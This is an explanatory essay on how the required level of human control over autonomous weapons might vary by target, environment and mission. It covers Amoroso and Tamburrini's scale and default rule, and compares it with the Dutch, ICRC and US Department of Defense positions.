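# Varying the required human control over weapons by target, environment and mission

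## Why one level of human control does not fit every weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for many years, mostly to defend against missiles. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular arms, and in 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. There is still no agreement on how much control that requires. One approach is to vary the required control according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it behaves. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer at the University of Cagliari, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the University of Naples Federico II, developed the main version of this approach between 2019 and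 2021.

Two weapons already in service show why the required level of human control might vary. Goalkeeper is a gun on a frigate that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down while an operator watches. Harpy is an Israeli munition that flies a search pattern for hours and dives on any enemy radar that meets its programmed criteria. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch government advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, places them in different categories because Goalkeeper's operator is "on the loop" and can shut the gun down, while nobody can stop Harpy's attack after launch. Both weapons pick individual targets that no human has picked, but their targets and circumstances differ. Goalkeeper fires at objects with nobody inside them, usually over open water, and an engagement is over in moments. Harpy can stay in the air long enough for the enemy to park a mobile radar beside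 a school.

### What counts as autonomous, and what counts as control

The definition above is a functional test based on whether a human intervenes, after the weapon is activated, in two tasks: selecting a target and engaging (attacking) it. The US Department of Defense adopted this test in a 2012 directive, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots use nearly the same wording.

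The British Ministry of Defence preferred a far more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, object that hardly any existing weapon could meet this definition, so the whole discussion would be about technology at some undetermined point in the future. British diplomats drew that conclusion in 2016, when they told the CCW that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist".

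The functional test has the opposite problem of being too broad. It covers missile defences, systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets, robotic sentries, some guided missiles, loitering munitions (weapons that stay over an area searching for a target) and arguably landmines. Goalkeeper and Harpy both meet the test, which offers no way to tell which of them is a cause for concern. This is one reason the debate moved from defining autonomy to specifying control.

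The phrase for that control entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always stay under human control. Its own military doctrine was less firm. A Ministry of Defence note of 2011 described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and then remarked that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors. Article 36 replied that every individual attack needs meaningful human control (MHC), and listed what this requires at a minimum:

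- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for suggesting this object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- Action: a human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Article 36 argued that setting some parameters for the mission is "clearly not sufficient" for meaningful control, since nobody imagines a weapon without any. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each require fresh thought about the target and the surroundings.

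*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, bases the concept of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer told them to, without understanding why, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether the human was supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's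 human rights clinic (IHRC), calls for control over the selection and engagement of targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, the United States told a 2015 CCW meeting that the concept was "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban, while Israel called it "vague". Both complaints are understandable, because the phrase implies a minimum level of control without specifying it.

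Most attempts to set the threshold for human control start from three duties in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they may strike an air-defence radar but not the radar of a purely civilian airport. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, so the same air-defence radar may be off limits to a large warhead while it stands against the wall of a full hospital. *Precautions* requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, so a commander might have to check the target a second time, wait until the school next door has emptied, or call the attack off.

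Commanders have no formula for deciding when civilian harm becomes excessive. The Ministry of Defence had written that distinction and proportionality would be "difficult for a machine to solve", and Article 36 thought this wording revealed the mistake of treating them as problems with a solution. States and legal scholars disagree about what to count as harm or military advantage and how to treat missing information. Individual people therefore have to judge, and the law develops through their judgements and the arguments over them. If that is right, better software would not remove the objection to delegating the judgement, but the objection would be weaker where there is little to judge, as when a missile is flying at a warship in an empty sea.

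### The three roles that human control must preserve

The main arguments against autonomous weapons are also, more or less, the main arguments for meaningful human control. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) derive from each argument a function that a human must perform if control is to be more than a formality. The human must act as a fail-safe actor, an accountability attractor and a moral agency enactor.

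A weapon can attack civilians or cause excessive damage around a lawful target because it malfunctions, or because it works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. IHL therefore requires a fail-safe actor, someone who can prevent these outcomes. The argument for giving this role to a human is that machines misperceive things in ways soldiers almost never would. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that anyone looking at the pictures would catch.

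The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that such worries overlook how badly people behave. He says soldiers violate the laws of war because they are afraid, angry or frustrated and want to survive. A robot has no such emotions or drive to survive, he argues, so its designers can give it conservative rules for opening fire that it will not break to save itself. Arkin concluded that "ethically restrained" weapons might one day comply with IHL better than human fighters do, but he listed "daunting problems" to solve first, including developing software that can tell targets apart well enough.

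The reply holds even if Arkin is right about the future. A machine that makes fewer errors overall than a trained soldier will still make different ones, and a person involved in the decision would have spotted some of them. The law requires all feasible precautions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that it is at least doubtful whether a commander can remove human judgement altogether and still meet that requirement. This seems a good argument for having machine and human work together, but it assumes that the human's interventions help on balance, which will not be true of an exhausted operator who overrules a system that was right. The bus and turtle examples also come from image classifiers of the 2010s, and it is unclear how well they predict the errors of a weapon fielded today.

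**Accountability attractor.** Criminal courts punish individuals, and a conviction for war crimes generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. An autonomous weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier had chosen to do it. The commander could say she could not have foreseen a bizarre error of perception. The programmers could say they had no part in deciding where to use the weapon, and the officials who reviewed it could say they could not have tested it against every possible battlefield. If all these defences are sound, nobody is guilty of what was in substance a crime. Philosophers and lawyers call this the accountability gap. To prevent it, human control must ensure that at least one person knew enough, and decided enough, for a court to hold them responsible.

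Not everyone believes there is an accountability gap. AIV and CAVV titled their discussion of it "A shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap". The philosopher Susanne Burri similarly argues that a conscientious officer deploys an autonomous weapon only in contexts where it can identify sufficient conditions for killing permissibly, and that an officer who deploys it anywhere else is responsible for the damage.

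Whether this closes the gap depends on what the officer can know. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, defines control in a way that helps explain why. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not follow if she did not give the order. This definition allows some chance of failure. But to claim such control over an autonomous weapon, she must be confident that the battlefield it meets is relevantly similar to the one she had in mind when she launched it. She can be confident of this when the weapon is used against missiles at sea. In a city, among civilians, opposing forces and perhaps other machines, her picture is incomplete from the start and keeps getting worse, which strengthens her excuse. Burri's answer therefore works well for some uses and badly for others, and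 the size of the gap varies accordingly.

Some writers would fill the responsibility gap by making the state that deploys the weapon pay for all harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. The two Italian authors reject this as a substitute for criminal punishment. Compensation repairs damage, but it does not declare an act wrong and attribute it to a person, as punishment does.

**Moral agency enactor.** The last role is based on human dignity. If a machine decides who dies, the people it attacks cannot appeal to a shared humanity, because no person is on the other side. The philosopher Robert Sparrow says that even in war, people must acknowledge the personhood of those they kill. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, he says, "there is no one who decides" whether its target lives or dies, which he finds profoundly disrespectful. Human control must therefore ensure that decisions affecting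 people's lives, bodies and property trace back to a moral agent.

Burri again disagrees. She argues that a robot that attacks an enemy combatant because of its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey is inconsiderate, since neither can show or withhold respect. Her critics answer that she has turned a decision about a life into a check on whether the target is legitimate, which removes a soldier's choice to spare an enemy he may lawfully shoot.

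Burri and Sparrow do not quite address each other's arguments. Burri is talking about the machine, while Sparrow's complaint is better aimed at the people who sent it, who intended it to attack things of a certain kind in a certain place. The main question is whether deciding about a kind of target amounts to deciding about each person who turns out to belong to it. A similar question arises with an artillery barrage, whose gunners may not know whom the shells will hit. Anyone who accepts the barrage needs to explain what the machine adds. The most plausible answer is that it puts more time, more ground and more possible targets between the human decision and the death.

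Some also argue that autonomous weapons threaten peace and stability by making wars easier to start and speeding them up beyond human reaction times. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this argument seriously but make little use of it in deriving the required human control, because it is less useful for determining exactly what the human controller should do.

On their account, the three roles apply to every weapon, but the amount of control needed to fill them varies. An alert operator with an off switch may be enough for Goalkeeper but probably not for Harpy. A policy that prescribes one level for all weapons therefore has to be too weak for some or too strict for others, and this is true of the three leading candidates.

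### Control at the planning stage only

The most permissive proposed standard counts human control as sufficient if people exercise it before launch. Its best-known version comes from two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, which distinguish a narrow loop from a wider one. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and engages a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, which includes formulating objectives, selecting targets and weapons, planning the attack and considering the consequences for civilians. A human may be absent from the narrow loop and still play a decisive role in the wider one. People choose the type of target, the area and the length of time, and the weapon then reacts to signals according to rules people have set. In the advisers' view, the weapon does not really decide anything. The human decision to use force comes earlier, when the weapon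 is activated rather than just before the shot.

The Dutch government adopted this position. According to a document of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, an autonomous weapon goes into action only after humans have weighed the choice of target and weapon and the likely collateral damage, and humans assess the effects afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the general policy "boxed autonomy" because the human defines a box of target parameters, time and geography within which the weapon operates freely.

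They accept that the box suits much deliberate targeting, in which attackers know the objectives in advance and can map them with confidence. It works poorly for dynamic targeting, in which targets turn up during the operation, because the human who drew the box could not have assessed them. Even a target known in advance is a problem if its surroundings change. Civilians may walk into the area, and enemies try to act unpredictably. If a munition searches for hours, the facts that justified the launch may no longer hold when it strikes. A fail-safe actor is still needed after launch, but nobody is in a position to fill that role. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* draws on David Akerson's legal point that the state owes civilians a duty of care throughout the attack, but after launch has no agent who can influence events so as to comply. The ICRC similarly told the CCW's expert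 group in 2019 that control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what IHL requires.

This criticism sometimes understates the defenders' case, because the wider loop still limits when a commander may activate a weapon. AIV and CAVV insist that she must first thoroughly understand the risks, including how likely the weapon is to misinterpret its sensor data and whether its parameters leave room for attacks on false targets. If she cannot foresee the consequences well enough, she should not activate it. The Dutch cabinet set a further limit in an exchange recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The green party GroenLinks had demanded at least a human on the loop for all such weapons. The cabinet replied that autonomous weapons, responsibly used, are under meaningful human control, and that it rejected a separate class of "fully autonomous" weapons that are not under such control.

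That answer makes the case for the wider loop depend on circumstances, because how much a commander can foresee varies with the weapon, the place and the hours between launch and strike. Planning alone will therefore be enough in some cases and far from enough in others. The claim that the weapon merely follows human rules fits a munition with a list of radar signatures better than one whose software learned to recognise targets from examples, since nobody wrote down the rules the software learned. Among the critics, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a box so small in space and time that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to the human who drew it. The remaining disagreement is over how small the box must be, and a policy that only requires careful planning does not settle it. The Dutch government asked for the advice to be reviewed, and AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems*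 (2021) updated it in time for a CCW review conference late that year.

### No autonomy at all

At the other extreme, a human selects and engages every target. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "denied autonomy" and associate it with the lawyer Thompson Chengeta. It fulfils the three roles very well, because a person considers each attack before it happens, can stop it, can be held accountable for it, and is the moral agent who chose it.

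Requiring a person to approve each shot would rule out missile defences, which hardly anyone objects to. These weapons have to react faster than a person can give approval, so a navy that insisted on it would put its crews at serious risk. Their targets are objects, their surroundings are usually predictable, and the danger to civilians is low. CNAS (2015), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that a threshold this high did not reflect how armed forces fight or which weapons people have long accepted. Failing to stop a missile also kills people, so if the purpose of control is to protect human life, forbidding the defence works against that purpose.

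Supporters of strict control can answer that one exception leads to others. Article 36 warned of a slippery slope in 2013. It knew the argument that ship-mounted missile defences are lawful because an operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. But it complained that British doctrine accepted such weapons without saying how to set those limits, so the same reasoning could be extended to one new system after another. The worry is reasonable, but it is an argument against vague exceptions, and a short list of precise ones might address it.

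Some opponents of autonomous weapons have made an exception to their strict rule. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that the roboticist Noel Sharkey helped to found, set apart a class of weapons that "sense and react to military objects". These weapons repeat a small set of defined actions from a fixed base, in structured surroundings, while humans constantly monitor them and can shut them down fast. The strict rule still covers everything else, but it is no longer uniform, because somebody has to decide which weapons belong in the class by looking at their targets, surroundings and behaviour.

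### A human supervisor for everything

One possible compromise is supervised autonomy, in which the weapon selects and engages targets while a human watches and can override it. The US directive of 2012 describes supervised weapons as ones whose operators can end an engagement, including when the system fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It allowed them to defend crewed sites and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. It did not propose supervision for every weapon. GroenLinks came closer to that in the Dutch exchange, when it asked for supervision as the minimum.

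Supervisors can intervene effectively only if they have enough time and attention. If weapons become faster, including weapons for attack, decisions will be made too quickly for supervisors to stop them, yet the formal requirement for supervision will still be met. People also tend to trust a machine's choices too readily, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite evidence that this gets worse when people can only overrule choices already made. A supervisor who cannot react in time is not a fail-safe, and it would be hard to blame them for an attack they had half a second to prevent. Supervisors also exercise little moral agency if their only part in a decision to kill someone is not objecting.

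AIV and CAVV acknowledged that a person supervising a weapon may be too late to stop a wrong engagement, but pointed out that he can still shut the system down afterwards and step in if the software fails or an enemy hacks it. How much this protection against a second mistake helps depends on how serious the first one is. It may be enough if a gun has wasted ammunition on a decoy, but not if a munition has hit a bus.

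This problem affects even the weapons that seem best suited to supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2017 that operators of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, have only split seconds to veto an interception, so they are mostly unwilling or unable to challenge the system, which in effect works autonomously. Two years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini counted supervision with a veto as acceptable control for Iron Dome. The two statements are hard to reconcile if safety depends entirely on the veto. They fit together better if safety depends mostly on what the weapon shoots at and where, and the supervisor is there chiefly to shut it down when something goes wrong.

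The United States told the CCW's expert group in 2018 that there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote this statement with approval, but they still want one rule for all weapons that is strict by default and lists its exceptions. They resist the conclusion, which a government might draw, that no general rule is possible and that each state should review its own weapons and exchange good practice with the others.

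### How the proposal took shape

The 2017 article already sorted weapons by the control they need, but on a different basis. It gave priority to arguments from duties and rights, considered consequences where those duties and rights did not apply, and supported full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack only objects. It did not yet include a scale of control that a treaty could use.

That came in August 2019 with *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a working paper for ICRAC. It contains nearly the whole proposal: the three roles, a five-step scale of control adapted from Sharkey, a strict default, and if-then rules for the exceptions. Under this proposal, full autonomy was now incompatible with meaningful human control, and defensive systems needed a supervisor. *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter essay for the European Society of International Law, made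 the same case to international lawyers that year. Its title refers to the requirement of meaningful human control, which the authors thought was still "little more than an empty box".

In a 2020 review for a robotics journal, Amoroso and Tamburrini named the three uniform policies and described the alternative as "prudential" as well as differentiated, meaning that the strict level applies wherever states have not agreed on a milder one. They also renamed the first two roles, previously called a "fail-safe mechanism" and a "catalyst for accountability". Their companion chapter for lawyers, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, added "principled" to the description because every exception must preserve all three roles. They gave the fullest statement of their position in a 2021 article, which answers Burri, bases the case for the accountability gap on Himmelreich's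 definition of control, and compares their default rule with the ICRC's May 2021 proposal for new treaty law.

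## Setting the scale of control and the default

A policy that varies the required human control over weapons needs a scale of control and a default for cases nobody has considered yet. Amoroso and Tamburrini took their scale from Noel Sharkey, with small changes, and set the default near its strict end.

### The five levels

The scale runs from L1, with the most human control, to L5, with the least. Each level describes who selects a target and who engages it. For example, if an army uses an armed drone to look for enemy howitzers in a valley, the level describes who selects a howitzer as the target and who fires on it.

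- L1: a human selects the target, engages it and initiates any attack. The operator searches the valley through the drone's camera, finds a howitzer and fires at it.
- L2: a program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses which to attack. The screen marks four possible howitzers. The operator has to compare them, and to reject all four if none is a lawful target.
- L3: a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. The screen marks one howitzer, and nothing happens until the operator says yes.
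- L4: a program selects and engages targets under the supervision of a human, who can override its choices and abort the attack. The drone starts its attack run by itself. The operator has to notice any mistake and stop the attack in time.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets according to goals that humans set at the planning or activation stage, and no human is involved after that. The operator's work ends at launch.

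An early version appeared in *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), which Sharkey wrote with Maya Brehm, then a consultant for Article 36. They based it on research into supervisory control, the study of how people oversee machines that do part of a job. Engineers in that field had graded automation since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. At the highest level, the computer decides everything regardless of human input.

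Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, also gives each level of control a verdict and justifies the verdicts with psychology. People use fast, automatic thinking for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, and slower deliberation for things like diplomatic decisions. Stress or time pressure easily disrupts deliberation. People then fall back on automatic thinking, which leads them to suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever answer is on offer and ignore evidence that is not in view. For example, they may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy fighter when he is protecting his goats from a wolf they have not noticed.

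Sharkey therefore asks whether an operator at each level has a real chance to deliberate. At L1, his ideal, he expects the operator to know the target area at the time of the attack, notice changes since planning, take an active part, have enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to abort quickly. L2 could be acceptable if the operator really deliberates about the suggestions.

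He rejects the other three levels. Against L3, he cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. He considers L4 worse because the short time to veto leaves the operator no time to doubt. His example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. He rejects L5 because no human takes part in either task.

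### What Amoroso and Tamburrini changed

According to a footnote in the 2019 working paper, the changes to Sharkey's scale mainly concern L4 and L5. At L4, Sharkey gives the human "restricted time to veto". Amoroso and Tamburrini dropped the time limit and described a supervisor who keeps the power to override and abort. This makes L4 much broader, as it now includes both someone watching a slow vehicle for ten minutes and a missile defence crew with two seconds to react.

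The broader wording makes L4 sound safer than it is for the weapons the authors have in mind, since missile defences leave the supervisor the least time. The authors partly concede this in another footnote, where they suggest a special regime for attacks too sudden or too numerous for human reactions. It might include a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles, so that an operator notices when something is odd.

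At L5, they added the reference to goals that humans set beforehand. In Sharkey's version, which lacks that reference, a program attacks "without human involvement", a description that defenders of the wider loop would dispute.

The wording also differs at L1, though the footnote does not single this out. In Sharkey's wording by 2018, a human "deliberates about a target before initiating any attack". The two Italians use the 2014 wording, in which the human only selects the target and attacks it. A soldier who fires at a target without deliberating would satisfy the 2014 wording but not the later one.

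The biggest change is in how they use the scale. Sharkey accepts L1 and, with conditions, L2, whereas they treat both as the norm and allow L3 and L4 as exceptions. The concession is smaller than it looks, because Sharkey's position on defensive weapons was already softer than his verdict on L4 suggests. His own organisation had put defences that react to military objects in a separate category, and in 2014 he and Brehm noted that Phalanx, Mantis and Iron Dome had so far operated in uncluttered places without civilians, and that their operators could do little more than switch them on and off.

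### What the scale does not measure

The numbers are ordinal. They rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them, so it makes no sense to average them or to say that L4 has half the human control of L2. The steps are unequal, although the working paper makes one step sound like a standard amount when it calls L3 "a one-step lower level of human control" than the default. Between L3 and L4, the effect of human inaction reverses. If jamming cuts the radio link, a weapon at L3 holds its fire, while a weapon at L4 carries on. Sharkey objects that IHL presumes a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and that a weapon that attacks unless somebody intervenes undermines this presumption. The step from L4 to L5, by contrast, may be tiny if the supervisor had only half a second to intervene.

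The order of the levels holds only when other things are equal. A supervisor at L4 who watches a single slow vehicle may have better control than an operator at L3 who has to approve forty targets an hour. The levels also overlap. Sharkey warns that an operator who sees a ranked list will tend to accept the target at the top, and an operator who always does so is in effect just approving the system's choice, as at L3.

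The scale is also limited because it describes the moment of engagement and leaves out most of the planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini chose this deliberately, quoting Estonia and Finland, which told the CCW's expert group that "the most critical point" is the last interaction between human and weapon before the weapon delivers force. But a munition that searches an empty patch of sea for five minutes and one that searches a city for nine hours are both at L5, though almost everyone would see a difference between them.

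*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, largely agrees with the Dutch advisers that the human decides by activating the weapon. It adds that this decision may be substantially the same as with a manually operated weapon, depending on how much scope the operator gives the software. The argument works well for the five-minute search but less well for the nine-hour one, where the human's decision covers more ground and is based on much less information. A better scale might include a second number for how much the humans had decided before launch.

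Software can also take over work done long before a weapon is fired. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike has itself become a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive. This matters most for L2. If a program has narrowed ten thousand objects to four, the person who picks one of the four is at L2 and meets the strictest standard anyone is likely to negotiate, even though the program did nearly all the selecting.

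The scale also does not distinguish an informed approval from a hurried one. An operator who studies a target for ten minutes and one who clicks after two seconds are both at L3, so the scale does not address Roff and Moyes's complaint about people who press a button on a computer's cue. Amoroso and Tamburrini address it by requiring, in addition to the right level of control, training and designs that let operators understand what the machine is doing and why. In 2019 they wrote that weapons that fail the design requirement are incompatible with meaningful human control at any level, and that many systems based on deep neural networks would fail it.

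*Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), a set of slides presented at the University of Pennsylvania, separates proposals that list permissible control features, as this scale does, from proposals that state general criteria for any arrangement of humans and machines. It places both the uniform policies and the differentiated one in the first group. Sharkey's five conditions for the operator are closer to general criteria. "Sufficient time for deliberation" is closer to what people care about than "L2" is, but two governments could argue indefinitely about whether a weapon allows it, whereas engineers can usually determine the level from the weapon's design. That is a considerable advantage for a treaty, as long as nobody mistakes the level for the whole requirement.

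### The default rule

Every weapon and every use of it must be at L1 or L2 on this scale, unless states have agreed on an exception that allows less control. The exceptions are "bridge rules", which specify the level for a given combination of target, environment and weapon behaviour.

The default requires a human to find the target, or at least to choose it from several, because a person who only has to approve a target is more likely to do so without thinking. This is stricter than most versions of the promise governments often make to keep a human in the loop, which an operator would satisfy by approving every target at L3.

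In the working paper, exceptions to the default cover specific types and models of weapons used in specific ways. A gun that defends a ship against missiles at L4 would return to L1 or L2 if its owner fired it into a crowded harbour. A new weapon also starts at L1 or L2, and the state that invents it has to persuade others to allow less human control.

The proposal rules out L5, except inside a box small enough to make every targeting decision traceable to a human. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate this limit with fire-and-forget munitions, which home in on a target without further guidance. Most of these lock on to a target that a human has picked, so they are at L1. Some can fly in a salvo against several tanks that are moving close together, and coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each munition then picks its own tank, which resembles L5, but they conclude that the salvo is at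 L1 because the person who fired it ordered the destruction of that particular line of tanks.

They reach a different conclusion about the British Brimstone missile when it searches for a target in a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out. Brimstone cannot loiter and would be wasted if it found no target, so the operator must already believe that there are valid targets in the box. Even so, they find a link missing between the human's decision and the choice of target. They call it a borderline case but would not make it an exception.

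As support, the authors cite the Royal Air Force's urgent request for a modification in 2007, made because an earlier Brimstone that worked only autonomously was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The manufacturer added laser guidance so that a human could select the target. The authors conclude that even the main users of such weapons have doubts about autonomy in attack. But the episode shows only that the autonomous mode was wrong for Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often in the same places. The same air force might have accepted it against a tank division in a desert. That would be a reason to vary the level of control, as the authors propose.

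The two munitions also show an odd jump in the scale. As the human's order becomes more specific, control goes straight from L5 to L1 once people agree that the human chose the targets, instead of rising gradually through L4 and L3. The rating depends heavily on where that point lies, but the only guidance for finding it is the word "traceable".

### The argument from uncertainty

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini call their default "prudential", and they begin their case for it by arguing that a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict. British military doctrine held that an automatic weapon's outputs are foreseeable once its rules are known. The two authors reply that the surroundings help determine what a machine does, so someone who knows the rules perfectly may still fail to predict its behaviour in a city under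 attack. The enemy also has machines, and two systems that react to each other can produce results that neither side tested for.

They add that advocates and opponents alike regard it as a "serious possibility" that autonomous weapons will violate the rules on distinction and proportionality, and they know of no qualified participant in the debate who denies it. They also discuss Roff and Moyes's remark that it may be difficult to spell out the appropriate level of control for each use, because so many circumstances matter. If nobody can work out the right level for every case in advance, some cases will have no assigned level. It is prudent to start these cases at the level that best protects the three human roles, and to relax it when states are satisfied that a lower level protects them too.

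The "serious possibility" of violations does not by itself justify the strict default. There is also a serious possibility that soldiers will violate the law, and nobody proposes to keep them out of every situation that states have not listed. But armies have long known how frightened or angry people behave and have built training and military justice around it, while they have seen much less of how learned software fails in combat. A fault in one copy of the software is also present in all the others, so it can affect many weapons. If these are the reasons for the strict default, it should loosen as evidence accumulates, which the procedure for exceptions allows.

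An obvious objection is that a strict default may forbid uses that would spare civilians. A commander might have to stop a column of tanks near a village. She could order an artillery barrage, which is at L1 because humans choose the target and fire at it, or launch munitions that search a small area and attack only vehicles that match a tank. The default allows only the barrage, even though the barrage may well kill more villagers. The legal duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so the prohibited munitions could even be the better choice under IHL.

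*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes a related case. It argues for prohibiting weapons that leave the human out of the loop, but holds that some weapons with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. It also argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons is not necessarily a barrier to using them under some restricted conditions. If that is right, uncertainty justifies tight conditions of use, but it is less clear that it justifies a default that excludes L4.

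Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that the procedure for exceptions exists for such weapons. A government with evidence that its munitions are safer than a barrage can show that evidence to the other governments and ask for an exception, and the default gives it a reason to collect the evidence. They could add that much of the benefit does not depend on the machine selecting targets. Software that cancels an attack when it detects a bus leaves the choice of target with the human, so it is compatible with L1.

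This answers part of the objection. But the commander near the village cannot wait for a conference, and if exceptions require consensus, one state can block an exception that would save lives. The default therefore leads to some civilian deaths as well as military inconvenience. How much harm it does depends on how quickly states can agree and on whether the weapons are as discriminating in combat as they were in tests.

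### What happens to a case that nobody listed

Other schemes also vary human control with the circumstances, and the quickest way to compare them is by how much control each would require over a weapon that its authors did not foresee. One example is a munition that patrols a stretch of road and attacks uncrewed supply vehicles. There is no one inside its targets to harm, but it is an offensive weapon, its targets appear during the operation, and civilians may use the road. None of the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest covers it, so an operator would have to select each vehicle or choose from candidate targets that the munition identifies.

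The ICRC's position of May 2021 starts from two prohibitions. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. It would regulate all the others through a combination of limits: on the types of target, on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates, and on the situations of use, for example to places where there are no civilians. Humans would also have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. (The ICRC returned to the question of targets in a proposal of 2026.)

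On the scale, this means L1 or L2 for attacks on people and L4 for attacks on objects. The road munition attacks objects, so a state could use it at L4 if its effects were predictable enough and the state kept within the limits. It would probably not meet these conditions on an open road but might inside a closed military zone. The two Italians regard the ICRC's scheme as differentiated too, and they think its limits would lead to L1 or L2 in all but a few circumstances. They object that the scheme has no restrictive default for whatever falls outside the two prohibitions, which leaves room for a state to decide for itself.

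Still, the ban on unpredictable weapons works as a partial default. It prohibits a new kind of weapon that nobody understands, without anyone having to list it first. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently", because under the ICRC's scheme the state that wants to use the road munition is the first to judge whether it understands the weapon well enough. Under the stricter rule, that state's judgement has no effect until other states agree.

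The United States has used graded categories since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's guidelines were meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive has three grades, compared with five on the scale. The semi-autonomous grade, in which a human has selected the individual targets or the specific group of targets, covers L1, L2 and arguably L3. A supervised autonomous weapon corresponds to L4, and an autonomous weapon without a supervisor to L5.

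Under the 2012 text, some uses needed no special approval: semi-autonomous weapons generally, the supervised defence of crewed sites and vehicles, and autonomous weapons that applied non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment. Senior officials had to approve anything else before development and again before fielding.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), told the CCW's expert group that this wording reflected a deliberate decision to permit weapons "programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. People have often read the directive as requiring more than it does. In 2014, for example, Sharkey and Brehm described it as requiring a human in the loop for the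 time being.

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the 2012 version of the directive. The U.S. Department of Defense replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January of that year. In the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) stressed that people who authorise or operate these weapons must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The new directive also kept the reviews before development and before fielding.

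The newer text, however, extends the exemption for supervised defence to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as those weapons attack equipment. The 2019 working paper justified L4 by the need to protect places and vehicles with people in them. That argument for allowing less control is weaker for an uncrewed machine, because failing to defend it loses money and perhaps the mission, but no lives on board.

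The road munition would go to senior review under either text. This resembles the Amoroso and Tamburrini default, in which a short list of uses is permitted in advance and everything else needs approval. Unlike that default, the directive lets American officials approve the road munition themselves, and it does not prohibit any level of autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini would welcome the directive's categories as a yardstick for national weapons reviews, but they point out that a weapon that fails an American review today may pass later because the policy has changed.

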